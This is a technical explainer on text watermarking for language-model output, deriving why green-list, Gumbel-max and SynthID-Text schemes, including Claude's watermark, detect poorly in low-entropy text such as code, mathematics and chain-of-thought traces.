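# Why text watermarks are weak in code, mathematics and chain-of-thought reasoning

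## How a watermark is placed in text and read back

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a text's wording that lets the holder of a secret key test whether a particular language model wrote it. The watermarks that AI companies now build into their products work through the choice of words and add no hidden characters or labels. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At many points several tokens would do about equally well, so the software uses a random number to pick one. A sampling watermark replaces those random numbers with numbers computed from the key. Readers see ordinary prose, but someone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the words agree with them more often than they would by chance.

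A watermark depends on the model having more than one plausible next token to choose from. This happens often in an essay but much less in a computer program or a worked calculation, where most tokens follow from the ones before.

### The next-token distribution

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of token k, whose logit is l_k, is exp(l_k) divided by the sum of exp(l_i) over the whole vocabulary. The provider or the user can adjust these probabilities through several settings. Temperature divides every logit before the softmax, so a value below 1 sharpens the distribution and a value above 1 flattens it. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. The software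 then draws the next token from the resulting distribution, called the next-token distribution.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives two examples that show how much these distributions differ. "Overcast" and "grey" are equally good continuations of "The weather today was cold and", while "2 + 2 =" has only one good continuation.

Entropy measures this difference. It is H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the candidates, and the natural logarithm gives it in nats. Two equally likely words have an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the model puts 99.9% on "4" and 0.1% on a single rival, the entropy is about 0.008 nats, nearly ninety times less. A token drawn from such a distribution is called a low-entropy token. Lowering the temperature reduces entropy further. Halving it squares the odds, so 999 to 1 becomes roughly a million to 1 and the entropy drops to about 0.000015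 nats. At temperature zero the software always takes the top token, so there is no random draw for a key to influence.

### The secret key

The idea of swapping the source of randomness goes back to Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent a year at OpenAI. In a November 2022 talk, published as *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he proposed choosing each token with a cryptographic pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key but is always the same for the same input. An OpenAI engineer, Hendrik Kirchner, had built a prototype, and a few hundred tokens seemed enough for a reasonable signal. Aaronson also considered keeping a database of everything the model has written. Besides the privacy problem, a match would prove little when the model produces a text simply because it is the likely text, such as a list of the first hundred primes. Such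 predictable text is a problem for watermarks too.

In the schemes described here, the pseudorandom function takes as input the key and the last few tokens of the text, called the watermark window. Because the window is in the text itself, the detector can recompute every pseudorandom number without the prompt and without running the model, so detection takes little compute. But the detector also lacks the model's probabilities, so it cannot distinguish a token chosen over similarly likely alternatives from one that was the only plausible choice.

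### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the scheme that is easiest to follow. Before each new token, the software hashes the preceding token, turning it into a number that looks random but is always the same for that token. It uses this number to split the vocabulary into a green list, holding a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest. It then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, applies the softmax and draws the next token as usual.

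With δ = 2, the odds of any green token against any red one rise by a factor of exp(2), about 7.4. If the model assigns equal probability to "overcast" and "grey", and only "overcast" is green, then "overcast" comes up 88% of the time. If the model gives "4" a 99.9% probability after "2 + 2 =", and "4" is red while its only rival is green, "4" still comes up 99.3% of the time. The bias is deliberately mild because a strict ban on red tokens, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe first as a simpler version, breaks text when the only right continuation is red, as "Obama" may be after "Barack".

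To read the mark back, the detector rebuilds the lists and counts green tokens. Text written without knowledge of the lists should contain about γT of them in T tokens. The test statistic is

z = (green tokens − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

the surplus of green tokens in units of its standard deviation. In one example from the paper, the green list held a quarter of the vocabulary and the model wrote 36 tokens. Nine should have been green by chance, and 28 were. That puts z above 7.

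Any such score has a p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high. For the 36-token example it is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold, which sets the false-positive rate, the share of unmarked texts that the detector wrongly flags. A threshold of z = 4 gives a rate of 3 in 100,000. Power is the share of marked texts that the detector flags at a given false-positive rate. Power has to be reported with that rate because a detector could reach perfect power by flagging every text, marked or not.

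Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured detection power on about 500 continuations of news articles, each 200 tokens long, generated with a small open model, OPT-1.3B. At a threshold of z = 4, the detector caught 98.4% of them. The misses were mostly low-entropy texts, typically memorised passages, and the detector caught every text when the researchers excluded the lowest-entropy quarter of the sample. Power therefore depends on the text as well as the scheme, and a figure for news prose does not show how well the same detector works on a Python file. The paper's example of text too predictable to attribute is a one-line loop that adds up an array.

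Repetition causes a separate problem. The same pair of tokens always gets the same colour, so a human author who writes "Barack Obama" forty times may collect forty green tokens from one coincidence. The paper's remedy is to count each repeated sequence only once. Ordinary prose loses few countable tokens this way, but source code loses more because its idioms recur.

### Gumbel-max

The green list changes what the model writes. If one token has 90% probability and its only rival has 10%, with δ = 2 and exactly one of them on the green list, the first token's probability falls to about 77%, averaged over the two cases. A watermark is distortion-free if each token keeps the probability the model gave it, averaged over keys. Aaronson's scheme, usually called Gumbel-max, has this property. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper on a watermark that builds on Gumbel-max,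 describes the scheme clearly.

The pseudorandom function takes the key, the window and a candidate token v, and returns a number R_v between 0 and 1. The software computes R_v^(1/p_v) for every candidate, where p_v is the model's probability for it, and picks the token with the largest result. When candidates are equally probable, the one with the largest R is picked. For example, if "grey" and "overcast" each have probability one half, the exponent is 2 for both. With R = 0.64 for "grey" and R = 0.81 for "overcast", the results are 0.41 and 0.66, so the software picks "overcast". But R hardly matters after "2 + 2 =", where the probability of "4" is close to 1. If "4" has R = 0.2 and a rival with probability 0.001 has R = 0.99, the rival's exponent is 1,000 and its result is about 0.00004, while the result for "4" stays at about 0.2.

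Choosing the token with the largest R^(1/p) preserves the model's probabilities. Maximising R^(1/p) is the same as minimising (−ln R)/p. If R is uniform between 0 and 1, then −ln R follows the exponential distribution, which describes waiting times for random events, and dividing it by p gives a waiting time with rate p. The candidate with the shortest waiting time becomes the next token. Among independent exponential waiting times, the chance that a given one is the shortest is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates are the model's probabilities and sum to one, so token v is chosen with probability exactly p_v.

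The detector recomputes R for each token in the text and sums −ln(1 − R). High values of R add much more to the total than low ones, with 0.81 adding 1.66 and 0.2 adding 0.22. In unmarked text, each R is a uniform random number, so each term has mean 1 and the total over T tokens follows a gamma distribution with shape T. The p-value is therefore exact, without the bell-curve approximation that the z-test uses. An unmarked text of 200 tokens scores 200 on average and exceeds about 234 one time in a hundred, so a threshold of about 234 gives a 1% false-positive rate.

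A drawback of Gumbel-max is that the same prompt yields the same answer every time, because nothing random remains once the key is fixed. If a window recurs within a text, so do its numbers, which can trap the model in a loop. The guarantee that each token is distortion-free does not prevent either problem, because it holds on average over keys, and a provider uses one key for many texts. Sander and colleagues restore variety by switching at random between two keys.

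### The tournament in SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, describes a different method, Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which marks the output of Google's Gemini. In the paper's experiments, the window is four tokens long. The software uses the window and the key to derive m functions, each of which assigns a 0 or a 1 to every token in the vocabulary. It then draws 2^m candidates from the next-token distribution, with repeats allowed, and pairs them at random. In the first round, the token in each pair with the higher value under the first function advances, with ties broken at random. The second function decides the second round, and so on until one candidate is left.

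Sebastian Raschka, who writes explanatory articles on language models, gives a small example in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*. Four words can follow "cold and": "grey" at 50%, "overcast" at 30%, "gloomy" at 15% and "cloudy" at 5%. Three functions give "grey" the values 1, 0, 1 and "overcast" the values 0, 1, 0. Eight draws produce four copies of "grey", two of "overcast" and one each of the others, which then compete in a three-round tournament that uses one function per round. "Overcast" beats one copy of "grey" in the second round, but another copy of "grey" reaches the final and wins on the third function. A detector that later finds "grey" after the same window of text can recompute 1, 0, 1 without a record of the tournament.

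The detector's basic score is the mean of all these values over the text. Unmarked text averages one half, and marked text averages more. With two candidates per match, the scheme is distortion-free. Let G be the total probability of the tokens that a function marks with 1. One round multiplies the probability of each of those tokens by 2 − G and that of every other token by 1 − G. Over random functions, a token gets a 1 half the time, and its average probability is unchanged. A program can apply these multiplications directly to the whole distribution, which is how Dathathri and colleagues could generally use 30 rounds without drawing about a billion candidates per token. Each round uses up some of the available entropy, so later rounds add less.

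If a window has already occurred in the response, SynthID-Text can use ordinary sampling for that token. This protects whole texts from the looping problem but makes the watermark somewhat harder to detect.

To check whether the watermark affected text quality, Dathathri and colleagues sent a random fraction of live Gemini queries to a watermarked model. Over about 20 million responses, marked and unmarked together, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. They also reported that SynthID had more detection power than Gumbel-max, especially at low temperatures, where entropy is scarce. Sander and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison, led by one of their own co-authors, in which Gumbel-max did much better than SynthID. Each result comes from people who build on the scheme they favour, so the ranking is best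 left open. The dependence on entropy is not disputed. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger models tend to be more certain of their next token, and that training on human feedback can narrow the distribution further. If so, better models leave less entropy for a watermark to use.

### Claude's watermark and the European marking duty

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic announced that its future Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text, and it described where the watermark would be weak. When a sentence names Newton's *Principia*, the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark can't affect it. Proofread text carries the mark only in the corrections. Anthropic also said, without giving a figure, that code has "generally less watermarking" than some other forms of text because so much of it has to be exact, though comments and other arbitrary wording can still carry the signal.

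The company also wrote that where an exact output is required "the watermark isn't applied". The published SynthID-Text needs no switch to turn the mark off for code, though that wording could suggest one. If every candidate in the tournament is "4", then "4" wins whatever the key, so the watermark has no effect on the program and leaves no evidence there.

European law prompted the announcement. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition until 2 December for systems already on the market, according to the European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The voluntary code, which helps companies comply, calls for marking that is effective and reliable "as far as technically feasible". Anthropic signed it in July, one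 of around 190 signatories. The transition is now over, and Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine for unmarked output as 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), the first draft of the transparency code, already asked for help finding feasible ways to mark AI-generated program code and very short texts.

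Few people can check a text for Claude's watermark. In August Anthropic promised a detection service "soon". By early December, its support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* described the service as a private preview for regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and similar bodies, plus selected enterprises that must verify their own output. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) found in late November that most people could not test a text. The restriction has some basis in the EU code. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code reserves less reliable checks, including watermark detection in free-form text, for specialists. Independent measurements of how much signal survives in code that Claude writes will have to come from the few who have access.

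According to the support page, the watermark covers Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and most current models without reservation, but text from six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry it when the user changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default. A developer who lowers the temperature on one of those models to get steadier code may therefore receive text with no usable watermark.

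Anthropic has not disclosed whether the watermark extends to chain-of-thought traces, the step-by-step text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. It says the watermark works at the level of the model and will apply to "all generated text", which, read literally, includes the traces. But neither the support page nor the August announcement mentions thinking text, and "generated text" could as easily mean the answer the user receives.

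## Why a near-certain token carries almost no signal

The evidence that a single token adds is its excess score, the expected detection score of a marked token minus that of an unmarked one. This score depends on the next-token distribution, and two simple distributions show the problem. In the even choice, two candidates have probability 0.5 each, as "overcast" and "grey" did, and the entropy is 0.69 nats. In the near-certain choice, one candidate has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01, which is still less certain than what follows "2 + 2 =", and the entropy is 0.056 nats.

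Suppose every token in a text involved the same kind of choice. If the excess score per token is e and an unmarked token's score has standard deviation σ, then over T tokens the surplus grows as eT and the noise as σ√T. The expected test score is therefore z = e√T/σ, which reaches the threshold of 4 when T = (4σ/e)². The token counts below come from this formula, which treats the total score as normally distributed. They understate the length needed for reliable detection, because about half of marked texts would still fall below the threshold at that length. Catching 98% of them takes more than twice as many tokens.

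### The green list

A green token scores 1 and a red one 0. With γ = 0.5, an unmarked token scores 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation σ of 0.5. Each of the two candidates is green half the time, which gives four equally likely cases. If both are green, the chosen token is green, and if both are red, it is red. Together these two cases average 0.5, the same as unmarked text, so the signal comes entirely from the other two, where exactly one candidate is green.

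With δ = 2 and an even choice, the model picks the green candidate 88.1% of the time when only one of the two is green. Counting the cases where both are green and where neither is, the green rate is (1 + 0 + 0.881 + 0.881)/4 = 0.690. In the near-certain choice, the model picks the likely token 99.9% of the time when only that token is green, but picks the rival only 6.9% of the time when only the rival is green. The green rate is then (1 + 0 + 0.999 + 0.069)/4 = 0.517. Reaching z = 4 takes about 110 tokens with even choices and about 13,800 with near-certain ones.

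Real distributions have more than two candidates, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues derived a general result for them. It uses a measure they call spike entropy,

S(p, β) = Σ p_k / (1 + βp_k),

summed over the vocabulary. (They write the constant β as z, which here already stands for the test score.) Like ordinary entropy, S is lowest when one token has all the probability and highest when the probability is spread evenly. The appropriate constant depends on the watermark's settings. With α = exp(δ), it is β = (1 − γ)(α − 1)/(1 + (α − 1)γ), or about 0.76 for γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. At those settings S runs from 0.568 for a certain token to nearly 1 for a uniform choice over a large vocabulary.

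Their Theorem 4.2 covers a text of T tokens whose average spike entropy is at least S*. The expected number of green tokens is then at least

γα / (1 + (α − 1)γ) × T × S*,

which is 0.881 × T × S* at these settings. If every token is certain, S* is 0.568 and the bound is exactly half the tokens, the same as for unmarked text.

The proof first assumes that a token k is green. Its boosted probability is then αp_k divided by the total weight of all tokens, which depends on which other tokens are green. By Jensen's inequality, replacing the random colours of the other tokens with their average effect can only lower the result, which leaves αp_k/(1 + (α − 1)γ) × 1/(1 + βp_k). Token k is green with probability γ, so multiplying by γ and summing over the vocabulary gives the bound for one position in the text. Summing over all positions gives the theorem.

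Kirchenbauer and colleagues checked the theorem on 200-token news continuations from OPT-1.3B. The average spike entropy was 0.807, for which the theorem predicts at least 142.2 green tokens. The texts contained 159.5 on average, and z = 4 requires about 128. From the bound, the researchers calculated that the detector should catch at least 98.6% of texts with average entropy, and it caught 98.4% of all texts. The two percentages agree partly by luck, because the same calculation with the measured average of 159.5 predicts that the detector should miss only about one text of average entropy in two million. The texts it missed had low entropy. For example, one was an interview in a sports report that the model reproduced almost word for word (S = 0.58, z = −1.1), and another followed a rigid template of dates, times and hockey statistics (S = 0.62, z = 2.4).

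The bound is loose where entropy is low. For the near-certain choice it gives a green rate of 0.506, but the true rate is 0.517, so the bound captures only about a third of the excess over 0.5. A detection plan based on it would require roughly 115,000 tokens instead of 13,800. The bound averages over the colours of the other tokens, which is a poor approximation when only one rival matters. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also found in their experiments that the bound is fairly tight for small δ and too pessimistic for larger values.

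*An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a calculation to show how badly the standard test does on low-entropy text. It takes 200 tokens with an average spike entropy of 0.608, a figure fitted to the paper's own low-entropy samples. The theorem then gives a lower bound of 107.1 green tokens. Even a lenient threshold of z = 2, which wrongly flags 2.3% of unmarked texts, requires 114.1, and the calculated miss rate is 84.1%. Because 107.1 is a lower bound, 84.1% is better read as close to the worst case, although the paper describes the true rate as higher. The standard test still does badly here, but the calculation does not establish exactly how badly.

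### Gumbel-max

The waiting-time argument that shows Gumbel-max is distortion-free also lets us calculate the signal. If the chosen token has probability p and pseudorandom number R, the winning time W = (−ln R)/p follows the exponential distribution with rate 1, regardless of which token wins. Solving for R gives R = exp(−pW).

If p = 1, then R = exp(−W), which is uniform between 0 and 1, exactly as in unmarked text, so a token with probability 1 contributes no signal. If p is small, the exponent is close to zero, so an unlikely token that is chosen almost always has R close to 1. In general, R follows the Beta(1/p, 1) distribution.

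The detector gives the token a score of −ln(1 − R). Sander and colleagues show that if the chosen token had probability p, its expected score is the harmonic number H(1/p). For a whole number n, H(n) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, and a standard formula extends H to values between whole numbers. A chosen token with probability 1 has an expected score of 1, one with probability 0.5 has 1.5, and one with probability 0.01 has 5.19. Before a token is chosen, the expected score is the sum of p × H(1/p) over the candidates.

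The even choice gives an average score of 1.5, which is 0.5 above the unmarked average of 1. The near-certain choice gives 0.99 × 1.0065 + 0.01 × 5.19 = 1.048, which is only 0.048 above it. Since σ is 1 for unmarked tokens, reaching z = 4 takes about 64 tokens with even choices and 6,900 with near-certain ones. The near-certain choice has one-twelfth the entropy of the even choice but needs more than 100 times as many tokens. These counts use the normal approximation. The exact gamma test is somewhat stricter for short texts and needs a little over 80 tokens instead of 64.

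For any distribution, the expected excess is between π²/6 − 1 (about 0.645) and 1 times the entropy in nats. When a token of probability p wins, the excess is H(1/p) − 1, and the token's contribution to entropy, before weighting by p, is −ln p. Both are zero at p = 1. As p falls from 1, the excess initially grows π²/6 − 1 times as fast as −ln p, and this ratio never drops below its starting value, which gives the lower limit. The excess also never exceeds −ln p, which gives the upper limit. For the near-certain choice, the limits are 0.036 and 0.056, and the actual excess is 0.048.

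In the near-certain choice, about 87% of the average excess comes from the 1% of cases where the unlikely token is chosen. When the likely token is chosen, it adds only 0.0065. In code and calculations, the unlikely token may well be a mistake. Suppose a developer keeps only programs that pass their tests, and every such unlikely token would have made a test fail. In the programs kept, the likely token was chosen every time, and reaching z = 4 would take about 380,000 of these tokens.

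### SynthID-Text

In SynthID-Text's tournament, a match can add watermark signal only if the two candidates are different tokens. The signal therefore depends on the collision probability, C = Σp², which is the chance that two independent draws from the next-token distribution produce the same token.

With probability C the two candidates are the same token, which has a 1 with probability 1/2. Otherwise the winner has a 1 unless both candidates have a 0, so it has a 1 with probability 3/4. The winner's expected value is therefore C/2 + 3(1 − C)/4 = (3 − C)/4. Dathathri and colleagues set out the underlying analysis in the supplement to their *Nature* paper, and Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026) restate it in this form in *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*. The excess over an unmarked average of one half is (1 − C)/4, which is 0.125 for the even choice (C = 0.5) and 0.005 for the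 near-certain one (C = 0.98).

With one round, the detector would need 256 tokens in the even case and about 163,000 in the near-certain one. More rounds help because each gives the detector another value to read, but each also makes the distribution more lopsided, which raises C for the next. With 30 rounds and all the values averaged equally, the detector would need roughly 85 and 17,000 tokens, respectively.

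| Scheme | Unmarked average | Even choice | Near-certain choice | Tokens for z = 4, even | Tokens for z = 4, near-certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list (γ = 0.5, δ = 2) | 0.5 | 0.690 | 0.517 | 110 | 13,800 |
| Gumbel-max | 1 | 1.5 | 1.048 | 64 | 6,900 |
| SynthID-Text, 1 round | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.505 | 256 | 163,000 |
| SynthID-Text, 30 rounds | 0.5 | 0.540 | 0.503 | 85 | 17,000 |

For every scheme, the last two columns differ by a factor of more than a hundred, which matters more than the differences between schemes. These figures are not enough to determine which scheme is best, because only the green list changes the model's probabilities. The SynthID-Text rows also use the plain average, and Dathathri and colleagues found that some other ways of combining the values detect more.

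Omidi and colleagues prove that as a designer adds rounds, the plain average's detection power first rises and then falls, eventually to the false-positive rate. By the late rounds, one token has nearly all the probability, so the values from those rounds are random and add only noise to the average. Near-certain tokens in a text have the same effect when the average is taken across tokens.

### Dilution by uninformative tokens

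A real program mixes free choices with forced ones. Suppose one token in ten is an even choice and the other nine are certain. Under Gumbel-max, the nine certain tokens have no excess, but each still adds a random score with a standard deviation of 1. The average excess falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The number of tokens needed grows as one over the square of the average excess, so it rises a hundredfold, from 64 to 6,400. Those 6,400 tokens include 640 even choices, ten times as many as the detector would need if it could separate them from the certain tokens.

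Entropy is often spread unevenly across the tokens of low-entropy text. In the distribution that Lu and colleagues fitted to their samples, only about 24 tokens in 200 had a spike entropy above 0.695, and the rest were at or near the minimum.

Human text dilutes an unweighted test in the same way as forced tokens, and Sander and colleagues measured this effect. They placed a block of 400 marked tokens inside unmarked Wikipedia text and made the document longer. Tests that scored the whole document no longer reached significance at the 1% level once it exceeded about 4,000 tokens. Searching for the marked block restored detection even at 12,000 tokens, but the search began to fail when they split the 400 tokens into five pieces of about 80. In a program, free choices are often scattered one or two at a time among forced ones, so there may be no block to find. A detector for such text has to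 distinguish free tokens from forced ones individually, for instance by weighting each token's score by its entropy.

### Temperature and top-p

Lowering the temperature reduces the excess because it widens any existing gap between candidates, though an exactly even choice stays even at every temperature. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the odds are 9 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds become 81 to 1 and the probabilities about 0.988 and 0.012. The Gumbel-max excess falls from 0.255 to 0.056, and the number of tokens needed to reach z = 4 rises from about 250 to about 5,000.

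Temperature therefore acts as a strength setting even for a distortion-free watermark, which has no strength setting of its own. In their benchmark tests, Sander and colleagues call a temperature of 0.6 mild watermarking and 1.0 stronger watermarking.

Top-p can remove the signal altogether. With top-p at 0.95, the likely token in the near-certain choice already passes the cutoff, so the software discards the rival and the remaining token has probability 1. The excess is then zero, and no amount of such text would reach the threshold. The 6,900 tokens calculated for Gumbel-max apply to sampling from the full distribution. Providers and users often set top-p below 0.99, and Sander and colleagues used 0.9 in their main experiments and 0.95 in their benchmarks.

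Anthropic warns that six older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark at non-default settings, including any change to the temperature. Loss of entropy does not fully explain this, because raising the temperature would add entropy.

### Raising δ

A provider that uses the green list can strengthen the watermark by raising δ, which works well in prose. With γ = 0.5 and a threshold of z = 4, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 76.7% of their 200-token news texts at δ = 1, 98.4% at δ = 2 and 99.6% at δ = 5.

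Raising δ strengthens the signal from a near-certain choice by making the model pick the unlikely token more often. At δ = 5, the model picks the unlikely token 60% of the time when that token is green and the likely one is red. The overall green rate rises from 0.517 to 0.650, and reaching z = 4 takes about 180 tokens instead of 13,800. But the unlikely token, which had a 1% chance without the watermark, now appears 15.5% of the time. In those 180 tokens, it would appear about 28 times instead of about twice. Many of those substitutions might pass unnoticed in an essay, but one wrong variable name or operator can break a program.

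Even δ = 2 does some harm here, since it raises the rival's share from 1% to 2.3%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured the resulting kind of accuracy loss on TriviaQA, a set of questions with short factual answers. They had two open models answer 50,000 questions with and without the watermark. With it, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 37.4% to 33.6% for FLAN-UL2 and from 29.6% to 25.9% for BLOOMZ. The watermarked answers had average z-scores of only 0.40 and 0.26, far too low for detection. The researchers call the set-up something of a worst case, because the watermark can only leave an answer of five to ten tokens as it is or change it.

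Dathathri and colleagues describe a comparable option for SynthID-Text, in which each match has more than two candidates. This makes the watermark stronger but no longer distortion-free.

### Counting repeated sequences once

All of these tests assume that the scores of unmarked tokens are independent, so the detector has to count a repeated sequence only once. Suppose it doesn't, and every combination of window and token in an unmarked text occurs four times. The total score then has four times the variance that the test assumes, so its standard deviation is twice as large. A threshold of z = 4 is then only two actual standard deviations above the mean. The false-positive rate rises from 3 in 100,000 to about 2 in 100, and a human programmer who writes repetitive code could be among those wrongly flagged.

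Algebra produces repeats just as code does. A worked solution may copy an expression such as "x² + 3x − 4" from line to line while changing only one part of it. If the detector counts each combination of a token and its preceding window once, the first copy contributes in full, and later copies contribute only their first few tokens, whose windows still include some of the new text before them. Sander and colleagues remove these duplicates before they compute a p-value. They say repeated windows are rare in practice when the window has three or more tokens, but their main experiments used prose answers to general questions, so this may not hold for code.

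Counting each repeated sequence only once loses less signal than the drop in token count suggests. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that a repeated sequence is likely to have low entropy, so removing the repeats can raise the green share of the remaining tokens and make the test more sensitive. When SynthID-Text switches to ordinary sampling for a recurring window, the later occurrences carry no watermark, so counting them would only dilute the score.

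A longer window also makes repeats rarer, but it makes the watermark easier to damage. With a window of five tokens, changing one token scrambles the colours of the next five as well. Renaming a variable throughout a program would do this wherever the name appears. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend windows of only two or three tokens for the basic scheme, which leaves more repeats for the detector to discard.

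## What no watermark can do when the output is nearly fixed

The token counts above are for particular schemes and for tests that add up scores, so a better scheme or test could lower them. Every scheme also faces a limit that depends only on how the model distributes probability over whole texts.

### A bound on every detector

A key and a detector together determine which texts count as marked. Suppose the detector flags any fixed text under at most a share α of all possible keys. This is a strict form of the false-positive rate, because it protects a human author whatever they write. Let P(x) be the probability that the watermarked model, averaged over keys, answers a given prompt with the text x. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, prove that the detector's power is then at most

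Σ min(P(x), α),

summed over all possible texts.

The bound holds because a text x adds to the power only when the model writes x and the detector flags x under the same key. The probability of both happening is at most P(x), the probability that the model writes x. It is also at most α, because the detector flags x under at most a share α of the keys. So x can add no more than the smaller of P(x) and α, and summing over all texts gives the bound. The proof holds however the key influences the tokens and however the detector computes its score, even if the detector has the model and the prompt.

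Suppose a model answers a programming request with the same program 90% of the time, and the detector's false-positive rate is 1%. The common program adds at most 1 percentage point to the detector's power, and all other answers together add at most 10, so the power is at most 11%. Averaged over keys, the detector catches at most 1.1% of the copies of the common program (0.01/0.90). Under any one key, it flags that program either always or never, so if it flags the model's copies, it also flags the same program typed by a student.

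If the model instead chooses evenly among N texts, the bound is Nα, up to a maximum of 1. Full power at a false-positive rate of one in a million therefore requires at least a million equally likely texts, or ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats of entropy over the whole text. Twenty even choices between two words provide enough entropy, regardless of how many forced tokens lie between them. A detector that tests several outputs together can pool their entropy.

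High average entropy does not guarantee that a watermark can be detected reliably. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) shows this with a model that usually stops at once and occasionally writes a long random string. If such a model stops at once 99% of the time and otherwise writes 10,000 random bits, its average entropy is over 100 bits. But the detector's power is at most 1% plus α, because 99% of the outputs are identical.

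A provider can gain power by changing the model's probabilities, but Huang and colleagues show that moving a share ε of the total probability from some texts to others raises the maximum power by at most ε. In the example of the common program, reaching 90% power would require moving at least 79 percentage points of probability. If the output is completely fixed, the power is at most α + ε, so nearly every detection requires a changed output.

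### How many tokens the best test needs

Huang and colleagues also describe a scheme that reaches the bound, in which the key determines one complete output. The detector regenerates that output from the key, the model and the prompt, and flags a text only if it matches exactly. If the output's probability P(x) is above α, the detector accepts a match only a fraction α/P(x) of the time, which keeps false positives within the limit. Changing a single token defeats the scheme, and detection requires the prompt, which is rarely available. They suggest using it on instruction datasets, which record each prompt with its response.

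A detector without the model or the prompt loses at most about 37 percentage points of power as the false-positive rate α approaches zero. The worst case is a model that chooses evenly among exactly 1/α texts. The detector doesn't know which texts these are, so it flags a random share α of all texts. It flags none of the model's texts with probability (1 − α)^(1/α), or about 1/e. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, raising the entropy from 13.8 to 15.3 nats cuts the miss rate from 37% to 1%. The proof shows that a scheme that achieves this bound exists but does not construct one.

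To obtain a rate per token, Huang and colleagues assume that all tokens come independently from one distribution with entropy h. For small h, the best distortion-free scheme needs a number of tokens proportional to

(ln(1/h)/h) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/β)),

where β is the share of marked texts it misses. The simple tests need a number roughly proportional to 1/h², since their excess score falls roughly in line with h. If entropy falls from 0.056 to 0.0056 nats per token, the simple tests need 100 times as many tokens and the best test about 18 times as many.

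The gap is already large for the near-certain choice with 99-to-1 odds. At the false-positive rate α of the z = 4 threshold, the bound allows a power of one half at about 170 tokens, whereas Gumbel-max needs about 6,900. The unlikely candidate appears 1.7 times on average in 170 tokens. It can appear in so many positions that any particular text containing it twice has a probability below α, so an ideal detector can catch that text every time. About 18% of the texts don't contain it at all. These texts are all identical, so even an ideal detector misses nearly all of them.

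Huang and colleagues tested their scheme with Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model, at a false-positive rate of 2%, and compared it with published benchmark results for other schemes. At a temperature of 1, it needed an average of 15 tokens for detection, while Gumbel-max needed 93. At 0.3, they needed about 60 and 890. Neither can work at temperature zero, but the green list needed 65 tokens there because it changes the output. The comparison favours the new scheme, which had the model and the prompt and did not have to survive editing. The researchers present it as evidence of a gap between existing schemes and the theoretical limit, and do not recommend their scheme over the others.

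Part of that gap comes from averaging scores. In *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) study distortion-free schemes that score each token 0 or 1 and compare the average with a threshold. They derive the largest difference between marked and unmarked averages that such a scheme can guarantee. This difference shrinks towards zero as the top token's probability approaches 1, but the noise in each score does not. Choosing better scores therefore cannot remove the inverse-square growth in the number of tokens needed for detection while the detector weights every token equally.

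### Watermark potential

Another measure of the available signal is watermark potential, which *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) defines as 1 minus the average probability of the tokens the model chose. It is zero for a deterministic model and approaches 1 when every chosen token was improbable. Choices between two equally likely tokens give a potential of 0.5, and near-certain choices give about 0.02 on average.

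Kuditipudi and colleagues prove a lower limit on the errors of any distortion-free watermark. They add the miss rate to the false-positive rate on unmarked text from the same distribution. A perfect detector has a sum of 0, and one that never flags anything has a sum of 1. In one form of their result, the sum for texts of m tokens is at least the average of

4^(−m × potential),

where any text containing a token with a probability below one half counts as zero. For 100 tokens that each have a 99.9% favourite, this gives at least 0.79, so any detector does little better than one that never flags anything.

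They also prove a detection guarantee for one of their own schemes, which uses inverse transform sampling. This method lays the candidate tokens end to end in a random order, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the one on which a keyed random number falls. With a shared sequence of n random numbers, a text of m tokens with potential a has an expected p-value of at most about 2n × exp(−ma²/288), apart from rounding due to the finite number of test resamples. The number of tokens needed for this guarantee therefore grows as 1/a², and it is about 640 times larger for near-certain choices than for even ones. The limit on all schemes depends on a rather than a², so the proofs don't establish how much a better scheme could improve on this one.

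Kuditipudi and colleagues tested a stronger scheme, related to Gumbel-max. They could reliably detect the watermark at p ≤ 0.01 from 35 tokens of output from OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, two models without instruction training, even after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens. On Alpaca-7B, which had been trained to follow instructions, only about 25% of responses to typical user requests reached p ≤ 0.01, although their median length was around 100 tokens. They attribute the drop to the responses' lower entropy.

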